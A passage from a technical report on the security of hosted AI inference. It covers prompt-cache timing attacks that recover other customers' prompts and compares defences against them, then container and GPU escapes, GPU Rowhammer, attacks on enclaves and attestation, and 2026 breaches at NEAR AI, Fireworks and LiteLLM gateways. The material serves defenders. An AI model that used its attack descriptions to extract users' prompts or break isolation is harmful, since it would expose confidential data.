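where λ is the rate at which the server removes entries. Suppose entries last ten minutes on average and a provider allows each account one request a second. At 111 requests per token, recovering one token takes just under two minutes, and the entry has an 83% chance of lasting that long. Recovering 20 tokens takes 37 minutes, which the entry has only a 2% chance of surviving. With ten accounts, however, the attacker needs less than four minutes and the chance rises to 69%. A rate limit therefore has to cover all of an attacker's accounts to be of much use.

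These limits protect a letter sent once better than they protect a system prompt, which is cached again with every new conversation. They offer almost no protection against the law firm in the earlier example, which needs to send only one request before the cache entry expires.

Existing evidence suggests that attackers can feasibly detect known documents and templates wherever strangers share a cache. Short fields with few possible values, such as a diagnosis in a standard form, are also at risk if the attacker knows the surrounding text. Nobody in these studies recovered a long, unpredictable prompt from another customer of a commercial service.

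### Separate caches and salts

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers. The loss of performance depends on how much text customers' prompts have in common. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Chu and colleagues measured reuse between users in three collections of prompts and found rates of 9%, 25% and 63%. In their tests, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2 to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8 to 39% for one with 70 billion.

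Adding a different secret salt to each customer's cache keys separates their cached prompts without giving each customer a separate area of memory. vLLM added a salt option after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, which concerned timing leaks from its shared prefix cache. Pennas and colleagues describe the salt as optional and set for each request, so installing a newer version doesn't separate customers unless the application or gateway sends a different salt for each one.

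The salt should come from the customer's verified login. If customers can choose their own salts, one who learns another's can use it to share that customer's cache. The salt must also be hard to guess, so it can't be a customer number.

Salting gives up the savings on public system prompts. To keep them, Sun and colleagues propose applying the customer's identity only after the public part of the prompt. In a replay of 5,713 requests, this kept most of the savings and cost an estimated 1.7 to 2.5% more than full sharing. It suits the insurer's standard instructions well, provided they contain nothing confidential. But vLLM's salt alone can't do this, because it applies from the first block.

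A simpler, partial defense is to share cached text only in larger units. When Song and colleagues required a match of at least four tokens instead of one, their attack's recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49%. vLLM's usual blocks are larger still, at 16 tokens. But larger units don't hide whether someone sent a long document.

### Selective sharing and added delay

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, which shares cached text between customers only if it classifies the text as non-sensitive. Each new cache entry stays private until it passes checks that run in the background. Simple rules look for sensitive items such as email addresses, a small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model classifies the remaining cases, which make up fewer than 8% of requests.

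In tests with long conversations, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B produced its first token 50% later with separate caches than with full sharing, and 12% later with SafeKV. For DeepSeek-R1, the delays were 118% and 34%. SafeKV also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. It prevented attackers from telling cache hits from misses in over 94% of cases on average, so some sensitive text still leaked.

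Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV for vLLM, since its code wasn't public, and found that it missed about 3% of prompts containing secrets. One missed prompt was "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without naming it. Their own system, CacheSolidarity, restricts sharing without considering what the text means. Once a second customer has reused the opening of a prompt, it stops other customers from matching anything beyond that point. This kept performance within 5 to 10% of unrestricted sharing, but an attacker whose first guess is correct still gets a fast answer.

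The remaining option is to delay answers to cached prompts so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider still saves GPU time, but customers no longer get faster answers. On a model with 8 billion parameters, Yan and Zhang measured 150 milliseconds for a cached sensitive request and 417 milliseconds when they delayed all such requests. Their system, Mirage, adds the delay only after an account has tried more than one continuation of the same sensitive opening. With Mirage, a single visit took 150 milliseconds, and requests during an attack took 418.

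Ordinary use can resemble an attack. For example, a doctor who quickly asks two different questions about the same patient record would trigger the delay, and the account would return to normal only after a pause of more than two minutes. The delay also fails if the response still reports how many tokens came from the cache.

Yan and Zhang ran three attacks against each defence on the 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives success rates with up to 10,000 guesses and the effect on people sending public, non-sensitive prompts.

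| Defence | Timing attack on the next token | Timing attack on a name and medical condition | Attack using reply order | Effect on time to first token for public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% | None |
| Separate caches | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | About 45% longer |
| Salted cache keys | 0% | 0% | 0% | About 45% longer |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | Almost none |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | Almost none |

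Mirage's developers chose these tests, and using public prompts favours systems that restrict only sensitive ones. The differences in protection are also too small to rank the four defences. An advantage of separate caches and salts is that they don't depend on recognising a secret or an attacker.

For medical, legal or personnel records, the extra delay is usually worth accepting for that certainty. The insurer could put each department that handles such records in a separate provider workspace or organisation. If it runs its own vLLM server, it could instead have its gateway add a different salt for each department. Colleagues in the same department would still share cached text, so most of the savings would remain.

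## GPUs, containers and confidential computing

Separate caches protect customers from one another only if the machine also isolates their programs. A cloud company may run several customers' programs on one machine, or even on one GPU, and those customers have no reason to trust each other's code.

### How customers share one machine

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so they start quickly and use little memory, but a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several simulated ones. Virtual machines need more memory than containers, but a customer who compromises the kernel of one is still confined to that virtual machine.

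A container can't normally use a GPU, because the GPU's driver runs in the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the containers. Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides access by adding the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to a container when it starts. The toolkit needs administrator rights on the host to do this, and it uses them while handling a container image that a stranger may have built.

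Operators can allocate GPUs to customers in several ways. With time-slicing, programs take turns of about a quarter of a second, and their data can stay in GPU memory between turns. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a fixed part of the memory. Giving each customer a whole GPU is the most expensive option.

| Boundary | What it should stop | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A program reading other customers' files or controlling the host | The shared kernel, the container software and Nvidia's toolkit |
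| Virtual machine | A customer with a whole operating system reaching the host | The hypervisor and any GPU software on the host |
| Time-slicing | A program reading or changing another program's GPU data | The driver and the memory chips |
| Multi-Instance GPU | The same, plus one customer slowing another down | The GPU's hardware partitions |
| Enclave | The machine's owner reading a customer's data | The processor, its secret keys and all the software inside |

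### Escapes through the container toolkit

In 2024 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container reach the host. Nvidia released a patch that September. In February 2025, iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reported that the patch was incomplete. Operators who had installed only that patch were still exposed to the remaining flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2025-23359.

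Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second escape, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. It involved a hook, a small program that the container software runs while setting up a container. The hook had administrator rights on the host but took some of its settings from the container image, so whoever built the image needed only three lines in its build file to choose what code the hook loaded.

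According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), the flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Operators who couldn't update at once could turn off the hook. Dataconomy (2025) notes that the host didn't have to be reachable from the internet, because an attacker could trick someone into running a malicious image or plant one in a repository. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a US government assessment that listed no exploitation, but the assessment dates from July 18, 2025, soon after the disclosure.

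The third flaw, CVE-2026-24260, became public on July 1, 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a score of 8.5. The flaw is of the same type as the 2024 one: the toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, which gave an attacker time to change it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as the fix, and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards.

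An old version of the toolkit is easy to overlook because the toolkit is part of the host, so a scan of the container image won't find it. These flaws matter most to companies that run other people's images, but the insurer could also be exposed if an employee tried out a model in a container from a public repository.

### Flaws in drivers, kernels and hypervisors

The GPU driver is a much larger program than the toolkit, and every container that uses the GPU can send commands to the driver. On September 30, 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its driver and its vGPU software, which shares a GPU among virtual machines. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the driver, 63 of them rated high and 35 medium. Some of the vGPU flaws were critical.

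Attackers have since used driver flaws against NHN Cloud, a large South Korean cloud company. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) covers a notice the company published on December 6. Intruders broke into containers in one of its regions and installed malware. The company also found traces of outside communication involving some customers' machines on a compromised hypervisor. It had not confirmed any theft of personal data. It had not named the flaws, so it is unclear whether the September updates would have stopped the attack.

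Linux kernel flaws can break the isolation of containers and virtual machines even when no GPU is involved. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes a flaw that gave a program in a container full control of the host. Exploit code for Ubuntu 26.04 was public before Ubuntu had a patch. A month later, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a customer's virtual machine read the host's memory in live systems at the hosting company Vercel, though researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

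Virtual machines are still a better boundary than containers between customers who don't trust each other. An operator can run each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, so that an attacker who escapes a container still has to get past the hypervisor.

### Data left in GPU memory

Programs can also leak data by leaving it in a GPU's memory. Each GPU core has a small, fast local memory that programs use for intermediate results. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that several makers' GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program on the same GPU could read whatever the previous one had left there. They called the flaw LeftoverLocals.

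On one AMD graphics card, researchers recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the card ran a piece of the victim's program. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. The attacker only needed to run an ordinary program on the same machine.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it in Nvidia GPUs, which most AI data centres use, so it mattered more for phones, laptops and workstations. Apple fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory between programs. Some older Apple devices still had the flaw when it became public. Operators who share an older non-Nvidia GPU should check that a fix exists for it and, on AMD hardware, that the fix is turned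 on.

### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. They produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and victim took turns using the card. The attacker found a bit it could flip in its own memory, then freed that memory so that the victim's program would store model weights there.

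The damage depended on which bit of a weight flipped. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold the exponent, the power of two that sets the number's size. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Average accuracy for five image classifiers fell from 71.26% to 0.08%.

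These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. Two other flips fell in bits that hold the number's finer detail and made almost no difference. The tests didn't include language models. A model that suddenly gets everything wrong is easy to notice, and reloading its weights would repair it.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that Nvidia was urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, one check byte appears to protect each 16 bytes of data. The code can correct one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the card may treat them as a single error and flip a fourth bit.

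ECC's check bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. In the GPUHammer tests, machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10% slower with ECC on. This tradeoff was reasonable because ECC would have corrected every bit flip GPUHammer produced.

### More flips than ECC can correct

The same group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares it with four earlier attacks by estimating the number of bit flips per gigabyte from a few memory banks with ECC off.

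| Attack | Nvidia card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

The paper gets its headline figure of 23,500 times as many bit flips by comparing the weakest attack on the A6000 with the new attack on the more vulnerable A5000. On the A6000 alone, the increase over GPUHammer is about 7,200 times. The GPU results are now close to those of the worst attacks on ordinary computer memory, which reach about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

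With this many flips, some fall in the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues attacked four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and caused 94 double errors and one triple error. A double error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one double error an hour, which would put a cloud GPU out of service for around 5.5 hours a day if each repair took 18 minutes.

The errors also let an ordinary program gain administrator rights on the host. The triple error allowed this without a crash. Double errors could work too, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, and 26 of the 94 double errors were in places useful for the attack. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

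The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for four types of card, but the researchers could turn on error correction (ECC) only on the A6000. The other three belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option, so some cloud customers can't use even this basic defence.

In August, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, relayed Nvidia's new advice to combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Nvidia expects a properly configured IOMMU to block or greatly limit the route to the host. The experiments only partly support this, because the double-error attack worked only with the IOMMU off, but the triple-error attack succeeded with it on. Triple errors are rare, though the researchers searched only a small part of the card's memory.

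A driver update can't repair the memory chips. Stronger error correction would help, but it takes more memory and bandwidth. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

In tests, the attack flipped no bits on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which someone who only sends prompts can't do. People who share workstation cards with strangers are most at risk. They can insist on a card of their own, so that no other user can corrupt their model's weights.

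### Confidential computing and attestation

None of these boundaries protects a customer from the cloud company, whose administrators can normally read the memory of any machine they run. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the processor encrypt an enclave's memory with keys that the host's software can't read. For AI, the enclave is usually a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, together with one or more Nvidia GPUs dedicated to that virtual machine.

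Encryption doesn't tell customers which software is reading their prompts. For that they need remote attestation, which works roughly as follows.

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
3. The hardware signs a report with a secret key that the chipmaker vouches for.
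4. The customer checks the signature, compares the software's hash with a published one, and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key.

The report can be written as

report = Sign(hash of the software, enclave's public key, random number from the customer)

The random number stops the provider from presenting an old report. Because the public key is part of the signed report, only the software the customer has checked can decrypt the prompt. If the source code is public, anyone can build it and confirm that it produces the published hash.

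Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that smaller providers use attestation as evidence that they don't keep customers' data. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the technique. Because a GPU in confidential mode can't serve several virtual machines, a provider that wants to share it among customers has to handle their requests inside one enclave. The software there then has to keep the customers apart, as on any other inference server.

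### Attacks with physical access

Two projects in autumn 2025 attacked enclaves through the wires between the processor and its memory. One of them, Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, used a roughly $50 circuit board to misdirect memory requests on machines with DDR4 memory. It broke the protection of both Intel and AMD enclaves.

TEE.fail, an attack from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It recorded encrypted data passing between the processor and memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with a signing key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used this to undermine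 attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that their threat models exclude attackers with physical access to the memory. They had already documented this exclusion, and stopping these attacks would require slower or more expensive memory encryption. But an enclave is often meant to keep out the machine's owner, who has that access. The exclusion matters little in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, where an administrator can't easily attach a circuit board unnoticed. It matters much more with a small provider that owns its servers, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is.

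### Gaps around the enclave

Attacks can succeed without breaking the enclave. Miller describes a 2026 intrusion at Phala, a company that offers only enclave-based inference. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave, then reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller believes the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

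Venice, which resells private inference, had a flaw in how it returned answers. The enclave encrypted each answer with a key that arrived with the request but outside its encrypted part, and Venice's server rewrote that key on every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the problem in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

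### The NEAR AI intrusion

In November 2026 an intruder got inside a NEAR AI enclave that was working as designed. NEAR AI sells private inference in which the client encrypts each prompt before sending it. Its enclaves run SGLang.

Miller traces the attack to a combination of faults. SGLang has an administrative address for replacing a model's weights, and the function that handles requests to it could run code hidden in incoming data, as with the unsafe worker messages described earlier. SGLang relies on the operator to protect this address with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Only the company's own proxy separated the address from the internet, and a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through. The attacker ran code on one inference server this way between November 6 and 8.

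NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, says the intruder could have observed requests in progress on that server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. The company doesn't say whether the intruder read any. The report also doesn't mention November 6 or 7, so customers who used the service on those days can't tell from it whether their requests were at risk.

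The intruder then moved from the server into other systems:

- From an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired, the intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and plan and balance details for some of them. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations or files.
- The intruder took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in an enclave.
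- Logs exposed the API keys of two cloud customers.

NEAR AI ended all active sessions, revoked administrator credentials and the two customers' keys, replaced the agents' tokens and took Private Chat offline. It deployed a fix on all its inference servers, replaced its remaining credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. It also contacted the users whose account details or agents it knew the intruder had accessed.

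The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) lists what remained unclear on November 10. NEAR AI had not given a CVE number or the affected SGLang versions, or said whether SGLang's developers had released a fix. It told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything, but didn't say whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the server. The browser maker Brave had announced in October that its assistant, Leo, ran some chats in NEAR AI's enclaves, but NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

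In its report, NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, but Miller attributes two of the three faults to the company's own configuration and proxy. Other SGLang operators can therefore set the administrator password and block the administrative addresses at the proxy without waiting for a CVE.

Attestation could not have revealed the attack to customers. The attestation report contains a hash of the software as it started, and the attacker took over that software without replacing it, so the hash would presumably have matched throughout. The hardware correctly identified the version of SGLang that was running, but that version had a dangerous function and no password. NEAR AI acknowledges this limit, writing that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

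Publishing the software gave outsiders a chance to find the problem, but attackers could read the same files. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of the provider's software images since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control addresses required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy, and later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door".

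Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software. The company zkSecurity did it in 2025, examining dstack, a set of tools that both NEAR AI and Phala use to run enclaves. He also knows of no private inference provider that pays researchers for reporting flaws in such software. NEAR AI says it now examines its inference software as rigorously as the enclave itself.

Providers can reduce the damage from the next flaw by removing administrative functions they don't need and by keeping credentials for other systems off the inference server. They can also give customers with especially sensitive data a separate enclave, though each enclave needs at least one whole GPU. Before the insurer sends medical files to such a service, it should ask who has tested the software inside the enclave and which internal systems that server can reach.

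## Hosting companies and gateways as dependencies

An enclave can protect a prompt while a model processes it, but customers also give hosting companies files to store and keys to other systems. In October 2026 attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which rents out open-weight models, and the breach affected users of Notion, Uber and the coding tool Cursor.

### What a customer hands over

A provider has to receive a prompt to answer it, but doesn't have to keep it afterwards. According to Fireworks AI's *data security* page, the company doesn't log or store prompts and answers for open models unless the customer agrees. Providers call this zero data retention, and customers need an audit to verify it.

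Other services depend on stored data. To train a model on its own claims letters, the insurer would have to upload the letters or let the provider fetch them from the insurer's cloud storage. The provider would then hold the trained weights as well.

| What the provider holds | Why it needs it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | To run the model | Text in progress, and older text if the provider keeps logs |
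| Account and billing records | To charge the customer | Contact details and patterns of use |
| Datasets | To train or test a model, or process many records at once | A large collection of records in one place |
| Weights of a private model | To run or continue training it | A copy of the model |
| Keys for other services | To let test programs call those services | Access to the services, at the customer's expense |
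| Keys to the customer's cloud storage | To fetch data directly | Everything the keys open, without breaking into the customer's systems |

The last kind of key is easy to forget because the data stays in the customer's own storage. Even if that storage is well protected, anyone who steals the key from the provider can read the data.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the public notices from all the companies involved. The intruder first reached settings for evaluation jobs, which test models, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored API keys and other secrets in these settings. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

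A second breach followed on October 24, a day after a security incident at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks' customers therefore also depended on a cloud company they hadn't chosen.

On November 9, Fireworks published a longer list of what the intruder had accessed. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the list included invoices and payment histories. For a limited set of accounts, it also included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An unnamed source said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing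 customer data. Fireworks has not confirmed that figure.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Fireworks says that it found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK or Nexus products and that it doesn't store payment card numbers. The three products keep no customer data by default. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November bulletin, adds that Fireworks had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers and had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

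Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells access to language models. Accounts differ on whether this group carried out both breaches. 杨 describes them as two stages of one attack, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks linked the group only to the first and didn't say who was responsible for the second. Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

### Notion's transcripts and Uber's drivers

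Notion, an online workspace for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. It also had Fireworks classify users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on November 4. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset, which contained real chat transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers on November 9, 16 days after the second breach and 34 days after Fireworks discovered the first. Notion doesn't say which breach exposed the transcripts.

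Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, but the content of a chat can reveal its author. Notion therefore told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had typed into a chat.

Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence of leaked prompts and Notion's notice can both be accurate, even though chat transcripts consist largely of prompts. Fireworks may have meant live requests, whereas Notion's transcripts were in a stored dataset. A zero-retention promise for inference doesn't cover files that a customer uploads for another purpose.

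According to David's timeline, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read Uber's data on October 7, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its connections. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber established on October 13 that the intruder had accessed personal information. By November 10, Uber had found no misuse of that information.

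The stolen records contained drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). Bot Mutiny's earlier figure of about 7,870 came from notices in only three states.

The location of the records is less clear. Claims Journal describes access to Uber's account with the provider, while David describes a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. If David is right, Fireworks could truthfully say in early October that it had no evidence of access to datasets on its own platform, even though the intruder had read Uber's data elsewhere. 凤凰网's *第三方供应商Fireworks AI遭黑客入侵，近15万Uber司机驾照信息泄露* (2026) reports that Uber confirmed Fireworks as the vendor, said the vendor had access to some of Uber's data, and referred further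 questions to Fireworks.

Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but "no alerts were triggered" because the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials. Detecting this kind of theft requires alerts for unusual behaviour by an approved user, such as a connection from a new location or a sudden large download. These alerts also go off when a provider starts a legitimate new job, so someone has to check them.

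### From a storage key to a tampered extension

Cursor suffered the longest chain of consequences. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes the following steps.

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area that it used for sharing data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data.
2. The storage area contained traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number included credentials that nobody had removed.
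3. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of the online services that Cursor's staff work with. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials.
4. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.
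5. Cursor removed the copies after about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users had requested the affected versions from the cache that day.

*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the altered extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could reach it. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never had the malicious copies. Cursor told anyone who had installed version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from its marketplace that day to follow its clean-up instructions, because uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

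The attacker needed very few credentials to start. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed in the traces. The attacker never reached the keys that sign Cursor's releases or the separate system that holds its product code. If Cursor had kept everything in one place, the attacker might have been able to tamper with the application.

Cursor did not state in its notice when the attacker obtained the key. The first Fireworks breach exposed keys that customers had stored there, so this key may have been among them, but neither company has said so. David also points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Notion says its systems were not breached, whereas Cursor accepts that the incident involved data it had shared, credentials it had issued and systems it ran.

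### Controls that would have broken the chain

Cursor's key was already fairly narrow. It could only read one storage area, so the thief could not change the data but could still steal it. A better key would open only the files for the current training job and expire when the job ends. This would require issuing a new key for each job, either manually or automatically.

Storage services can also refuse a key unless the request comes from an approved network. This would stop a thief who copies a key and uses it from another computer, but not one working from inside the provider's machines. Cursor has since extended such limits to more of its service providers "where possible". The limits work best if the provider connects from a few fixed addresses.

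Redaction removes sensitive text from a record before anyone stores or shares it. It would have been the most useful control for Cursor, because the attacker could use credentials in the traces to get into its internal services. Software easily recognises most API keys by their format, but it often misses an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. Companies should therefore also replace any credential that users have shown to an agent.

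Retention determines how much there is to steal. If a company shares a steady number of records each day and deletes them after a fixed period,

records exposed ≈ records per day × days kept

An insurer that shares 2,000 letters a day would expose 730,000 if it kept them for a year, and 60,000 if it deleted them after 30 days. Most of Cursor's traces were from 2025, so a 90-day limit would have removed them before October 2026. But developers couldn't then use the deleted records to train a new model or investigate an old fault.

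| Control | Notion | Uber | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow keys that expire | No effect on transcripts already at Fireworks | Fewer records within reach, if Fireworks didn't need them all | Fewer traces within reach |
| Network limits on keys | No effect on transcripts already at Fireworks | Effective if the intruder connected from outside Fireworks | Effective if the intruder connected from outside Fireworks |
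| Redaction | Fewer names and passwords in the transcripts | Effective only if the job didn't need drivers' details | Would have kept the attacker out of Cursor's internal services |
| Short retention | Fewer transcripts | Fewer driver records, if many were old | Most traces already deleted |

Providers also need to notify customers quickly. Uber heard from Fireworks three days after the first discovery, but Notion heard nothing for 27 days. A contract can require a provider to report any suspected misuse within a day or two, even before it knows whose data is involved, though customers will then receive some warnings that turn out not to concern them.

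### Why gateways gather keys

Suppose the insurer has 20 applications that each use five model providers. Without a gateway, developers would manage 100 separate keys or copy the same five keys into 20 places. A gateway needs only one copy of the five keys, and staff can change providers or withdraw one application's virtual key without affecting the others.

Keeping the provider keys in a gateway reduces the number of places where they can leak, but an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all five. A hosted gateway is a more valuable target because it also handles the keys or traffic of many other companies. *CacheProbe* showed that customers of a hosted gateway can end up sharing a prompt cache.

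Tools for testing and monitoring models collect AI providers' keys for similar reasons. In May 2026, Braintrust, which sells such tools, responded to a breach by telling every customer that had stored provider keys with it to replace them. SecurityWeek reports that at least one customer was affected and three others had noticed suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers.

### Gateway flaws that attackers exploited

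Apart from the hijacking of LiteLLM releases, attackers also exploited flaws in genuine releases in 2026, including CVE-2026-42271. Many gateways were also easy to enter because their operators had configured them insecurely. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz had scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or nearly 290, accepted a default master key or required no login.

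Wiz then looked for ways to turn such access into control of the whole machine. One flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let a logged-in user run code with full administrator rights through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are checks that an operator can write for prompts and answers. On a cloud machine, an attacker with those rights may also be able to take the machine's credentials for other cloud services. Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, made the gateway accept any made-up token as a valid login for connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. Wiz confirmed this flaw on hundreds of public gateways, but that doesn't show how many of them criminals had entered.

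CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added a LiteLLM flaw in early September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). On November 18 it added CVE-2026-40217, which can let an attacker run code on the gateway through an entry point that lacks the usual protection. Federal agencies have until December 2 to deal with it, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Other operators shouldn't treat those two weeks as a safe period, because attackers are already using a flaw by the time it enters the catalogue.

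Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, reports that VulnCheck's catalogue listed three more LiteLLM flaws as exploited on November 26. One of them, CVE-2026-136535, lets an attacker run operating-system commands. VulnCheck relied on public reports of attacks, which Torres had not confirmed, and neither CISA's catalogue nor its European counterpart included the three flaws. As with the LMDeploy flaw in April, checking CISA's catalogue alone was not enough to learn of the reported attacks.

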